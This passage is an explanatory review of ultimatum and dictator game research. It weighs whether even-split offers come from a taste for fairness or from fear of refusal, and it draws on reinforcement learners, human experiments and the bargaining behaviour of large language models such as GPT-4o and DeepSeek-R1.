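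With a bonus of 0.2 and ω = 0.5, proposers always chose half, but most responders would have accepted 30. At ω = 0.8, most responders again demanded half. Only the proposer's own fairness reward keeps the offer at half when ω = 0.5. When both players care only about payoff, a fair offer doesn't last once the responder's minimum is low, because the proposer learns to offer less. So if two proposers both offer half, we can tell which has a fairness reward by seeing which keeps offering half after the responder becomes willing to accept less.

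### Whether the offers are bimodal

In these studies, proposers trained only on payoff learn to make generous offers when responders keep refusing low ones. Responders can refuse because of a fixed rule, a simulated dislike of inequality, or, if they are patient, because they have learned to hold out against a proposer they will meet again. None of the studies clearly shows the two clusters of offers that Burnell and colleagues predicted.

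Zheng and colleagues come closest, because some of their pairs settle on half and others on the low offer. All the programs have the same reward and learning rule, so the difference comes from random starting values and early experience, which leave them with different expectations. But the programs had no option between 30 and 50 percent, so the gap between the two outcomes was part of the design.

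*Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008) allowed any offer between 0 and 10. Each learner played with its neighbours in a network and used a single number as both its offer and the least it would accept. In populations of only learners, these numbers fell to about 0.01. This is partly an artefact of the learning rule, which moves numbers down more easily than up. Other populations included agents that always offered 4.5 and refused anything less.

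If a share q of partners are fixed agents who demand 4.5 and the rest accept tiny offers, a tiny offer earns about 10(1 − q) on average and an offer of 4.5 earns 5.5. The larger offer is therefore better when q is above roughly 0.45. In populations of 50, the reported averages imply that learners' mean offer settled at about 2.2 when 30 percent of agents were fixed and about 3.7 when half were. Offers rose with the share of fixed agents, as expected, but the averages could come from offers clustered near zero and 4.5 or from offers spread between them.

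When an agent could drop a partner that offered less than the agent would accept, having 30 percent fixed agents was enough to bring the population average to 4.45. A proposer could now lose its partner by making a low offer. This is the closest these experiments come to including an outside rival, although no competitor makes a better bid.

A cleaner test would use Zhong and colleagues' first proposer, which has no memory of the last round, and a mixture of responders. Suppose half the responders accept any positive offer and half demand 50 out of 100. An offer of 1 then earns 49.5 on average, an offer of 25 earns 37.5 and an offer of 50 earns 50. After 100 trials of offering 1, the observed average payoff would typically be off by about 5, ten times the true difference between offering 1 and offering 50. Some learners should therefore settle on 1 and others on 50, at least for a long time,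 with few or none near 25. The learners would differ only in their luck in early rounds, since they would all have the same reward and face the same mixture of responders.

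## Human experiments that separate expectations from fairness

Experimenters can't choose a person's tastes as a designer chooses a program's reward, but they can change something that matters only to a proposer who fears refusal, or only to one who dislikes inequality. Researchers have removed the veto, asked proposers what they expect, changed the responders or the permitted offers, and added real competitors.

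### Taking away the veto

Without the veto, selfish proposers should give nothing, while those who offer half because they dislike being ahead should still give half. In Forsythe and colleagues' experiment, about half of the proposers offered an even split when the responder had a veto, but only a fifth of the dictators, whose offers couldn't be refused, gave half. If everyone who gives half as a dictator would also offer half to a responder with a veto, then about three in five of the even splits made under the veto came from people who would have given less without it. But fear of refusal can't explain why four fifths of the dictators gave something.

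The veto seems to matter less outside universities. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, ran both games over the internet with a representative sample of Dutch adults, including 377 proposers and about 260 dictators. Each chose one of eight splits of 10 euros, none of them equal:

| Share given away | Proposers | Dictators |
|---|---|---|
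| 0% | 0.5% | 7.3% |
| 15% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| 45% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| 55% | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| 70% or more | 2.4% | 4.2% |

The average offer falls by 6 points, from 50 percent of the pie to 44 percent, compared with a gap of 16 points in the experiments collected in *Social preferences across different populations*. Most of the change is a shift from offers slightly above half to offers slightly below it. These dictators don't form two clusters either, since three quarters of them gave close to half (45 or 55 percent).

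In dictator games, gifts depend heavily on circumstances that leave the payoffs unchanged. *Other-Regarding Preferences* (Halevy and Peters, 2013) lists several examples. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, and Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, hid the dictators' choices from the experimenter and had people earn the money first. Almost all dictators then gave as little as possible. Bardsley and List each found that almost all dictators behaved selfishly when they could also take money from the other player. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, many dictators chose to leave part of the money with the experimenter to avoid the choice altogether.

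A dictator in Fehr and Schmidt's model should ignore whether the gift is hidden from the experimenter and whether there is an option to take money, because a given gift leaves the same gap between the two players' payoffs in every case. Imagined competitors don't explain the results any better, because hiding the gift or adding the option doesn't make a competitor less likely to exist.

The results fit better with the idea that dictators give to look good to an imagined audience. A gift can't impress anyone if nobody can observe it, and when dictators are allowed to take money, leaving the other player's money alone may already look decent. Andreoni and Bernheim have modelled dictators who care what an audience believes about them. This explanation also relies on expectations, but they are about approval instead of a lost deal, and it assumes that dictators want approval as well as money.

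Being watched probably doesn't explain all of the giving. Bellemare and colleagues told participants that the researchers would not learn their identities, and 93 percent of the dictators still gave away some of the money, which they hadn't earned. Some may have felt observed because the survey institute credited the payments to their accounts, but that suspicion would have to be very common to explain gifts this large. These gifts are better evidence of a taste for sharing than gifts from students who know that an experimenter is watching.

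The same precautions have little effect on offers when the responder has a veto. Halevy and Peters hid choices from the experimenters and gave the proposer's role to the winners of a guessing contest, but proposers still offered 40 percent of the pie on average. An expectation account predicts this as long as responders remain just as likely to refuse.

### Asking proposers what they expect

A proposer's stated beliefs imply a most profitable offer, and proposers with a taste for fairness should tend to go above it.

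After the Dutch proposers had made their offers, Bellemare and colleagues asked some of them how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight splits, and asked the others how many would refuse. The answers about refusals implied higher acceptance rates. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the beliefs behind people's offers lay midway between the two sets of answers.

The table compares the true acceptance rates with the estimated beliefs of the model's baseline proposer, a woman under 35 with little education and a low income. (None of these characteristics had a significant effect on beliefs.) The payoffs, in percent of the pie, follow from multiplying each rate by what the proposer keeps:

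| Offer | Responders who accepted | Expected payoff | Believed acceptance | Expected payoff under that belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 | 11% | 11 |
| 15% | 15% | 13 | 31% | 26 |
| 30% | 32% | 22 | 42% | 29 |
| 45% | 93% | 51 | 54% | 30 |
| 55% | 91% | 41 | 59% | 26 |
| 70% | 68% | 20 | 49% | 15 |

The believed curve has roughly the right shape but is much too flat. A selfish proposer who knew the true rates would offer 45 percent. A selfish proposer with the baseline beliefs would have almost no preference between 30 and 45, and would lose money by offering 55.

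Yet 53 percent of proposers offered 55. In the estimated model, a more optimistic person expects higher acceptance of every offer. A selfish, risk-neutral proposer then prefers 55 to 45 only if they think fewer than about 20 percent of responders would accept 45, and only a few percent of proposers are that pessimistic. Risk aversion explains some of the difference. If proposers' utility is the square root of the money they receive, about a quarter should prefer 55. Guilt can explain the rest. With the baseline beliefs, someone who doesn't mind being slightly behind prefers 55 to 45 when their β is above about 0.63.

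Bellemare and colleagues estimated envy and guilt from the ultimatum choices twice, once using the proposers' stated beliefs and once assuming that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. They then used each set of estimates to predict the dictators' gifts, which they had left out of the estimation. The model that assumed accurate beliefs predicted that 67 percent of dictators would give nothing and almost none would give 45 percent of the money. The model that used stated beliefs predicted 7 percent and 44 percent for those two gifts, and the actual figures were 7 percent and 51 percent.

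The difference probably comes from the steepness of the acceptance curve. If we assume that proposers know how sharply acceptance rises between 30 and 45, self-interest explains most large offers and guilt explains little. Proposers' stated beliefs give them a much weaker selfish reason for large offers, so we have to attribute more of their generosity to taste, and the dictators were in fact generous.

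The stated beliefs are weak evidence in two respects: proposers gave them after making their offers and earned nothing for accuracy. Proposers who wanted to look consistent would have given answers that fit their offers better, which would favour the expectation account. Careless answers could have the opposite effect. If proposers gave numbers near 50 for every offer, their stated beliefs would look flatter than the ones they acted on, and some fear of refusal would show up as guilt in the estimates. The accurate prediction for dictators makes it unlikely that this error explains most of the result.

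Motives also varied within the Dutch population. Bellemare and colleagues simulated the choices of four groups of men without jobs, and all four mostly offered about half when the responder had a veto. The young and highly educated men gave the least as dictators. Their ultimatum offers therefore seem mainly strategic, while older and less educated men offered half because they wanted to.

*Actions and Beliefs* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2006), an earlier version of the study, had already found that differences in taste affect dictators' gifts more than proposers' offers, because of what proposers expect. The two versions differ on whether people who are optimistic about acceptance dislike inequality more or less than others.

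A single number is a less useful measure of belief than a whole acceptance curve. In *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game*, Azar, Lahav and Voslinsky (2015) had 34 proposers at Ben-Gurion University divide 50 shekels (about $14) in each of five rounds, with changing partners. After each offer, the proposer stated the lowest amount they thought the responder would accept. Of the 170 offers, 59 equalled this amount, 75 were above it and 36 were below it. Those 36 offers fell short by an average of 14 to 21 percent of the 50 shekels, depending on the round, and came from 15 of the 34 proposers.

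Azar and colleagues call these 36 offers inconsistent, because the proposers seem to have expected responders to reject them. But an uncertain proposer can have good reason to make such an offer. For example, a proposer might think the responder's minimum acceptable offer is equally likely to be 10 or 60 out of 100. Their average estimate is 35, but offering 35 earns only 32.5 on average, compared with 45 for offering 10 and 40 for offering 60, so the best offer is 10, which is 25 below the estimate. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that an offer above the stated minimum may be either insurance against refusal or kindness, so these counts can't distinguish between the two accounts.

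Azar and colleagues also report that proposers raised their offers after a refusal without raising their stated minimums. They suggest that a refusal makes proposers think responders vary more than they had assumed. But the evidence for the increase is weak, because responders mostly refused low offers, and someone who has just made an unusually low offer is likely to offer more next time anyway. In a simple comparison, a refusal raises the next offer by about 15 percent of the pie relative to an acceptance. Controlling for the previous offer reduces this to 6 percent, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

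### Changing the responders or the permitted offers

When responders become willing to accept less, selfish proposers should offer less, but proposers who strongly enough dislike getting more than the responder should still offer half.

Zamir describes an experiment that he and Eyal Winter ran with computer programs hidden among the human players. Groups of 12 to 20 people played 50 or 70 rounds with changing partners. As proposers, the programs drew their offers at random from a narrow range, such as 23 to 26 out of 100. As responders, they drew a threshold from the same range and accepted anything above it. In the sessions with 18 or 20 people, human proposers made these offers in the last ten rounds:

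| Range used by the programs | Most common human offer | Average human offer |
|---|---|---|
| No programs | 40 | 42.1 |
| 23 to 26 | 30 | 32.7 |
| 13 to 16 | 20 | 28.9 |
| 46 to 49 | 50 | 49.0 |

The 23-to-26 session had ten human proposers and seven responder programs. The programs always played with people, so a human proposer met a program in seven out of ten rounds. An offer of 30 earned at least 49 on average even if every human responder refused it, while an offer of 50 could earn at most 50. Offering 30 was therefore better if even a few human responders accepted it.

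These results are hard to reconcile with the population Fehr and Schmidt assumed, in which 40 percent of proposers offer half however little the responders would accept. With an average of 32.7 and a standard deviation of 5.7, at most about a tenth of the offers in that session can have been 50 or higher. In the other sessions with tough programs, the limit is about a fifth. Fair-minded proposers may have come to see 30 as acceptable because their partners kept accepting it, but a fixed dislike of inequality can't explain such a change. In a second set of sessions, Winter and Zamir told people that some partners might be programs, and the results did not differ significantly.

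Zamir also points to the ultimatum experiment that he, Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. In the last round, the most common offer in the United States, Yugoslavia and Israel was the one that earned proposers the most on average. In Japan, this was true of one of the two most common offers. The Israeli result is more informative because the most profitable offer there was 40 percent. In the United States and Yugoslavia it was half, which a fair-minded proposer would also have chosen.

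Kagel, Kim and Moser had players divide 100 points that could be worth more money to one player than to the other, and varied whether the responder knew what the proposer's points were worth. When the responder did not know, a 50–50 split could look fair even though the proposer earned much more money. Zamir reports that proposers offered less when they thought the responder would still accept. Whether the responder can see the inequality affects the risk of refusal, but it should not affect a proposer's own dislike of unequal payoffs.

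Halevy and Peters restricted what proposers could offer and did not change the responders' side of the game. They had 112 students at the University of British Columbia divide $55, with each proposer making several offers to different responders over two or three rounds. Proposers could offer any amount in two sessions, but had to offer at least $5 in another and at least $2 in the last.

Few proposers offer less than $5 out of $55, so a $5 minimum changes very little in Fehr and Schmidt's model. The few who would have offered less raise their offers to $5, and responders accept the same offers as before. If responders instead judge the proposer's intentions, an offer of $6 looks less kind when the lowest possible offer is $5 than when it is nothing. Responders should then refuse at least as often as without the minimum, and offers should stay the same or rise.

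Instead, the average offer in the later rounds fell from $22.26 to $17.56, and responders accepted low offers more often. The table gives the acceptance rates in those rounds and the payoffs they imply for the proposer, using the middle of each range and $25 for the top one:

| Offer | Accepted, no minimum | Expected payoff | Accepted, $5 minimum | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to $14 | 27% | $11.60 | 41% | $17.60 |
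| $15 to $19 | 50% | $19.00 | 88% | $33.40 |
| $20 to $24 | 79% | $26.10 | 89% | $29.40 |
| $25 or more | 97% | $29.10 | 100% | $30.00 |

The most profitable offer fell from about $25 to about $17, so selfish proposers who had learned from the first round had good reason to offer less. The expectation account explains the proposers' behaviour but not why responders became more tolerant of low offers.

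Halevy and Peters assume that responders dislike accepting offers from people who mainly want money. In their model, these proposers are the most eager for a deal, so they offer more than proposers who care less about money. A minimum offer forces everyone who would have offered less to offer the minimum. If only they offered it, responders would prefer to accept. Some greedier proposers therefore lower their offers to the minimum, until so many have done so that responders no longer prefer accepting to refusing. In the new equilibrium, more proposers offer the minimum than had offered that amount or less before, and responders accept it more often.

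A $2 minimum made no significant difference, which counts against the simpler explanation that a $5 minimum makes an offer of $10 look generous. If that explanation were right, the $2 minimum should have had an even stronger effect. The $5 result comes from a single session with 14 proposers, although Halevy and Peters had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment conducted on paper.

In *Testing Subgame Perfection Apart From Fairness in Ultimatum Games*, Andreoni and Blanchard (2002) tried to remove the responders' fairness motive. Their 120 participants, recruited at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, made one decision a day for ten days. Proposers chose an offer, and responders chose the smallest offer they would accept. In an ordinary version, each player faced one partner a day. In a "round robin" version, each player faced all ten people in the other role and earned the average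 result. The tournament version used the same matching but paid players by their rank among others in their role, from $5 for the best to nothing for the worst.

In the tournament, a refusal can only harm the responder's own rank. The proposers as a group receive the same total whatever happens, so refusing cannot reduce inequality between the two roles. If fairness were the only reason for refusals, minimums should have fallen to zero. If responders refused because they hadn't worked out how to earn the most, minimums should have stayed high until they learned.

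The average minimum offer responders would accept stayed around 20 percent of the pie in the ordinary and round-robin versions, but fell to about 10 percent in the tournament by the last day. Andreoni and Blanchard attribute about half of the responders' departure from selfish play to fairness and half to incomplete learning. This split is rough because the tournament was harder to understand, which could have slowed learning.

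On the last day of the first session, tournament proposers offered 19.8 percent on average, about half of what proposers offered in the other versions. In the second session, they offered 49.8 percent, although responders' minimums averaged only 10.4 percent. Fairness toward responders can't explain these offers, because offers in the tournament didn't divide any money between the two players.

The offers were not best replies to the responders' actual behaviour either. Minimums varied much more in the second session, with a standard deviation of 17.5 compared with 9.8, so the most profitable offer changed sharply from day to day. Proposers saw only their own average result, which made the best offer hard to find. Offers of half can therefore persist for at least ten rounds even when proposers have neither a fairness motive nor accurate expectations.

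### Adding real competitors

In another part of the four-country experiment, Roth and colleagues had nine proposers make offers to one responder, who had to take the highest. According to Zamir, the responder got all the money in every session. Selfish proposers should offer this much, since anyone who is outbid gets nothing.

Fair-minded proposers should also raise their offers. A proposer who refuses to go above half doesn't bring about an equal split, because someone else wins with a higher bid and the proposer is left with nothing, far behind the responder. Slightly outbidding that rival would earn the proposer some money and reduce the gap. Fehr and Schmidt's model therefore makes nearly the same prediction as self-interest, so we can't infer the motive from the rise in offers.

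Smaller amounts of competition are more informative. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, had 238 students in Zurich play one of four games for 20 rounds, with changing partners. When several responders accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to receive the offer. With two proposers, the responder could accept either offer or refuse both:

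| Players | Average share of the responder who gets the deal | Textbook prediction for selfish players |
|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 42% | 0 to 1% |
| One proposer, two responders | about 20% | 0 to 1% |
| One proposer, five responders | 12 to 14% | 0 to 1% |
| Two proposers, one responder | about 75% | 98 to 100% |

Textbook theory predicts that extra responders make no difference, because the proposer already gets nearly everything from one. But a selfish proposer who expects some refusals has a reason to offer less when there are more responders, because the offer fails only if all of them refuse. If half of responders would refuse a given offer, the chance that everyone refuses is 50 percent with one responder, 25 percent with two and about 3 percent with five.

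In Fehr and Schmidt's model, even generous proposers should offer less when there is more than one responder. The model averages guilt over all the other players, and a dollar given to one responder reduces average inequality less when the other responders get nothing. With n players, a proposer offers half regardless of the risk of refusal only if β, the weight on guilt, is above (n − 1)/n. This threshold is 1/2 with one responder and 2/3 with two, so a proposer with β = 0.6 no longer insists on an equal split once there is a second responder.

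The responders' behaviour separates the explanations. A selfish responder who makes no mistakes accepts every positive offer, however many competitors there are. With competitors, a responder who accepts might not receive the money anyway, so refusing by mistake costs less on average. If selfish responders sometimes refuse by mistake, and do so less often when it costs them more, refusals should become more common as competitors are added.

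Envious responders should instead refuse less often when they have more competitors, especially if they expect the others to accept. They refuse offers so as not to end up behind the proposer, and refusing doesn't prevent that if someone else accepts.

Fischbacher and colleagues asked responders what they expected competing responders to do. Responders refused offers less often as the number of competitors grew, mainly because of these expectations. Responders thus had a taste for fairness, but whether they acted on it depended on what they expected their competitors to do.

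When two proposers competed, the responder got about 75 percent, well below what either pure self-interest or Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts. Uncertainty about the other bid can explain the difference. Suppose a proposer thinks that the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. An offer x then wins with probability (x − 50)/50, so its expected payoff is

(100 − x)(x − 50)/50,

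which is highest at x = 75. If the rival were certain to bid 75, an offer of 76 would win every time, so 75 is a best reply only while bids remain unpredictable.

Fischbacher and colleagues explain the shortfall similarly, by adding random mistakes to Fehr and Schmidt's model. They kept Fehr and Schmidt's distribution of tastes, and the combined model came close to the average, median and most common accepted offers in all four games.

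Responders also have more bargaining power if they can turn down one proposer and wait for another. Zamir describes an experiment by Klaus Abbink and colleagues in which up to three proposers made offers to one responder in turn. Responders accepted the first proposer's offer in 68 percent of the 2,592 games. First offers averaged well above half the pie, often more than 60 percent. In 21 of the 24 sessions, average offers fell from the first proposer to the second and again to the third.

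An expectation account explains this pattern well, because each refusal leaves the responder with fewer proposers to turn to. The third proposer has no remaining competitors, and third offers averaged below half. Responders also often refused half the pie from earlier proposers. Hope of a better offer can explain these refusals, but envy can't, because an equal split gives the responder as much as the proposer. Still, the most common offers from all three proposers were between 45 and 50 percent, so many proposers seem to have stayed close to the customary split despite the competition.

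These experiments are evidence against the idea that proposers in the ordinary game imagine an outside competitor. With real competitors, average offers rise well above half and sometimes reach the whole amount. In the ordinary game, offers rarely exceed half, and Azar and colleagues recorded only 10 such offers out of 170. An imagined competitor could produce this pattern only if the proposer believed that the competitor would never bid more than half, and experience of real competition gives no reason to believe that.

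An envious responder's minimum acceptable offer is never above half, so the limit follows directly if the rival is such a responder. The competition results therefore fit this reading better than the one in which the rival is an outsider.

An experimenter could create this kind of rivalry with money alone by giving a prize to whichever partner earns more. Suppose the pie is 100 and the prize is 40, shared equally in a tie. If a selfish responder accepts an offer of 15, she earns 15. If she refuses, both partners earn zero from the pie and she gets 20 as her half of the prize. She should therefore refuse anything below 20, and a selfish proposer should raise the offer to about 20.

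Andreoni and Blanchard's tournament didn't have this effect, because players competed only with others in the same role. If responders refused more often when there was a prize for beating their partner, that would fit both accounts, but their minimum acceptable offers could distinguish the two. A selfish responder's minimum should be exactly half the prize, and an envious responder's should be higher.

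## What language-model agents offer and what they expect

The reward-only learners had no information about bargaining except their own results. A large language model is a program that learns to predict text, and its training text already includes discussions of the ultimatum game. Developers also train these models on human ratings, which favor helpful and agreeable answers. If such a model offers half the pie, the offer could have at least three sources.

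A language model may offer an even split because training gave it something that works like a fairness preference. It would then give up money for a more equal split even when the other player has no veto. It may instead offer half because it expects smaller offers to be refused, in which case it should offer less to a responder who will take less. The even offer could also be a habit copied from text, because people often answer "half" when they write about sharing money. In that case, the offer should change with the wording of the question but hardly at all with the payoffs.

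Asking a model why it made an offer doesn't settle the question, because its training text also includes the reasons people give. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that recent models refer to known results from game theory and behavioural economics in their reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer.

Newer models have since replaced the commercial models in the experiments below, and several of the experiments used old models to begin with.

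### GPT-4o's offers and stated beliefs

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) what it would do and what it expected the other player to do. The proposer chose between an even split of 100 points and one uneven split. If the responder refused, each player got 10. The questions came from the Tilburg experiment that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also used, so the model's answers can be compared with human ones.

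Suppose an even split is certain to go through. An uneven split that gives the proposer T points earns aT + 10(1 − a) on average, where a is the chance of acceptance. It beats the certain 50 only if a is above 40/(T − 10). The table compares this threshold with the average stated belief about acceptance:

| Uneven split | Acceptance needed | Humans' belief | GPT-4o's belief | Belief after selfish tuning | Belief after moral tuning |
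|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 80% | 91% | 72% | 50% | 63% |
| 65–35 | 73% | 88% | 71% | 50% | 69% |
| 70–30 | 67% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 62% |
| 75–25 | 62% | 83% | 66% | 33% | 56% |
| 80–20 | 57% | 79% | 61% | 32% | 26% |
| 85–15 | 53% | 72% | 36% | 31% | 5% |

The humans' average beliefs favoured the uneven split in every row, yet they chose the even split 51 percent of the time. GPT-4o chose it 96 percent of the time. Its stated beliefs favoured the even split in the first two rows and the last one, and favoured the uneven split by only 1 to 3 points in the other three. A little caution would therefore make all of GPT-4o's even offers look like best replies.

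GPT-4o's offers hardly changed with the payoffs. Under its stated beliefs, a proposer would earn about 53 points by choosing 80–20 but only 37 by choosing 85–15. The case for an even offer is therefore far stronger in the 85–15 game, but GPT-4o made one 92 percent of the time there and 94 percent of the time in the 80–20 game. Raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 made no difference either. A fixed habit explains this better than a calculation about refusals, although a strong enough taste for equality would also explain it.

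Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on a small set of worked examples. One version learned from 400 examples of selfish choices. Another learned from 400 choices by a "moral" player, who gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and to universalisation (its payoff against a copy of itself). All the examples were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player can cooperate or defect and the second player sees the first one's move. The ultimatum game therefore tested whether the new preferences carried over:

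| | Humans | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the even split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts the uneven split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| Expects others to accept it | 83% | 63% | 41% | 47% |
| Estimated guilt (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Estimated weight on universalisation (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Selfish tuning cut the estimated guilt by almost two thirds, yet even offers became slightly more common. This appears to support the expectation account. The selfish version predicted that others would often refuse uneven offers, which makes an even offer the best choice for a player who cares only about its own points. But its predictions were far too pessimistic. The Tilburg participants accepted 81 to 96 percent of the uneven splits, so an uneven offer to them would have earned 58 to 72 points on average.

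The selfish version's offer in the ultimatum game may have agreed with its stated beliefs only by coincidence, because this version made the cooperative opening move in all 18 games of three kinds. It cooperated as first player in every prisoner's dilemma, where its stated beliefs made this a mistake. In the first prisoner's dilemma, those beliefs implied that cooperating would earn about 28 points and defecting about 50.

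Its replies as responder are stranger. Someone who wants only points should take 20 instead of 10, but the selfish version accepted the 80–20 split just 14 percent of the time. The moral player's utility also calls for acceptance. The selfish version may have learned part of an answer pattern from its training examples along with the preference. A selfish second player never cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, so every selfish example ended with zeros for that player's choices. Lu and colleagues also say they included many games in which the first player should cooperate. An even offer followed by a refusal is likewise written as a one and then a zero. This doesn't explain why the moral version refused so often.

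### How far to trust a stated belief

All 400 selfish training examples assumed that 33 percent of first players would cooperate and that 28 percent of second players would return cooperation. After training, the selfish version of the model reported about 50 percent for both, even for the game that the examples described.

The original GPT-4o has a different problem, a gap between its own offers and those it expected from others. It made even offers 96 percent of the time but expected only 61 percent of other proposers to do so, while the human averages were 51 and 50 percent. This gap isn't irrational, and GPT-4o may have answered as if its partner were an ordinary person. But an ordinary person would have accepted the uneven splits more often than GPT-4o predicted.

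Lu and colleagues limited each reply to 20 characters, so GPT-4o had to give its choices and beliefs together without writing out any reasoning. As a result, the beliefs it stated may have played no part in its choices. People's stated beliefs in the human studies are somewhat credible because they helped to predict what other people gave as dictators. Nobody has yet shown that GPT-4o's stated beliefs have similar predictive value.

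By contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models built for step-by-step reasoning, almost never offered the even split on the same questions and usually accepted the uneven one. Language models therefore do not all make agreeable offers, even when they come from the same company.

### The same model with and without a veto

A dictator doesn't have to worry about refusal, because the other player cannot reject the split. Cook and colleagues gave dictator-style choices to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including versions of Mistral, Phi 4, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Most of the models chose something close to an even split. When Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to the choices, they found a stronger aversion to inequality than is usual in experiments with people.

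This rules out fear of the responder's veto as the source of those splits, but the apparent taste for fairness depended on how the decision was worded. The models kept more for themselves when Cook and colleagues presented the decision as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources. Switching from first-person to third-person wording also changed the results. A habit tied to the vocabulary of sharing would produce this pattern, but a real concern for the other person might too, if the new wording hides that someone else loses out.

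Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared the two games directly in ten models. They reused the instructions from a high-stakes experiment in Indian villages, with pies from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and asked each model 150 times under each condition. Only half of the models offered more when the other player had a veto:

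| Offered more with a veto | Gave more without a veto |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (except with the largest pie) | GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K1.5 |

Neither fairness nor fear of refusal can explain why the models in the right-hand column give more when the other player can't refuse. A proposer with a fixed taste for equality should offer at least as much when the other player has a veto, and so should a selfish one. The models may be reacting to the description of the game, perhaps because texts about dictator games emphasize generosity. GPT-4o is in this column, which is further evidence that fear of refusal didn't produce its even offers in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

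Of the ten models, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, best illustrates an expectation account. It gave almost nothing as a dictator. As an ultimatum proposer, it most often offered a single rupee but frequently offered much more, and in its reasoning traces it considered how little it could offer without risking a refusal. A selfish proposer who is unsure whether responders are tough would do the same. If the larger offers cluster near half the stake, with few in between, the pattern is bimodal and close to what Burnell and colleagues predict. If they are spread out, DeepSeek-R1 is more like a proposer who expects the chance of acceptance to rise smoothly with the offer.

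Polachek and colleagues also told the models to decide as a human would. Seven of the ten raised their offers, although most of those had already been more generous than the villagers. The instruction seems to have led the models to draw on an idea of human generosity rather than a better estimate of what people offer.

### Human and AI responders

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, changed the identity of the players. Each of six models proposed splits of $10 to $10,000, sometimes for itself and sometimes as adviser to a human, and the responder was either a human or another AI. All the partners were imaginary. The table gives the average offers, in percent of the pie, that their regressions imply for five of the models:

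| Model | For itself, to an AI | For itself, to a human | For a human, to an AI | For a human, to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 30 | 50 | 10 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28 | 20 | 43 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 90 | 73 | 3 | 18 |

The DeepSeek model's offers look like those of a selfish proposer who expects humans to refuse low offers and machines to accept them. Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model for its minimum acceptable offer. With a human proposer, the DeepSeek model's minimum was about 27 percent of a $10 pie and 13 percent of a $10,000 one. When advising a human, it recommended offering an AI just 10 percent, which a copy of itself would have refused every time.

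Gemma recommended offering almost nothing to a human responder, the player most likely to refuse. This offer is inconsistent with an accurate expectation of refusals, and it is hardly fair either. By contrast, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes a strong aversion to unfair advantage to a Gemma model, with guilt at 0.54 and envy at 0.45, and reports that the model accepts any positive offer. That acceptance conflicts with the envy estimate, because under Fehr and Schmidt's utility an envy of 0.45 leads a responder to refuse anything below about 24 percent of the total.

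Llama 3.3's average offer of 44 percent is similar to human offers, but it combines two kinds of behaviour. The model offered an AI nearly everything when it played for itself and nearly nothing when it advised a human. Offers pooled across the four situations would gather near both ends of the range because the question changed, not because of a small difference in beliefs about a rival. Within each situation and pie size, most models gave nearly the same answer every time, so a single question usually produced one cluster. Evidence for two clusters has to come from a model whose answers vary when the question stays the same.

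Most of the models' explanations mentioned the risk of refusal, and many presented fairness as a way to get a deal. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the very generous offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". This risk probably can't justify the offers. Mistral advised a human with $10 to give an AI $9 and keep $1, to be more certain of getting something. Offering $5 would let the human keep five times as much, so offering $9 is better only if it is more than five times as likely to be accepted. Yet the minimum that Mistral itself would accept averaged 47 percent, which is less than the half that a $5 offer gives. Its advice makes more sense if the model values reaching an agreement for its own sake, which training it to be agreeable could encourage.

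Some explanations also misdescribed the game, calling it zero-sum or recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although there was only one round. Araujo and Uhlig think copying from the experimental literature played little or no role, but these errors suggest the models were at least reusing phrases from elsewhere. As Araujo and Uhlig point out, an explanation doesn't show how the model arrived at its offer.

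They also calculated how much money each proposer lost by not making the best offer, assuming that humans accept 25 percent or more. They suspect that training for politeness makes models give too much away. GPT-5 mini, however, lost about 92 percent of the best available payoff when it advised one human facing another, mostly because it recommended offers so low that people would refuse them. One of its explanations was the textbook argument that a rational responder accepts any positive amount, which predicts human behaviour poorly.

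### Changing the instructions or the internal state

A more direct way to study an agent's motives is to assign them. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told proposers and responders to be greedy, fair or selfless. They call these instructions "prosocial beliefs", but the instructions describe what the agent should want, not what it expects. Separately, they had some agents reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, in 2,700 games of up to five rounds, with a new offer after each refusal.

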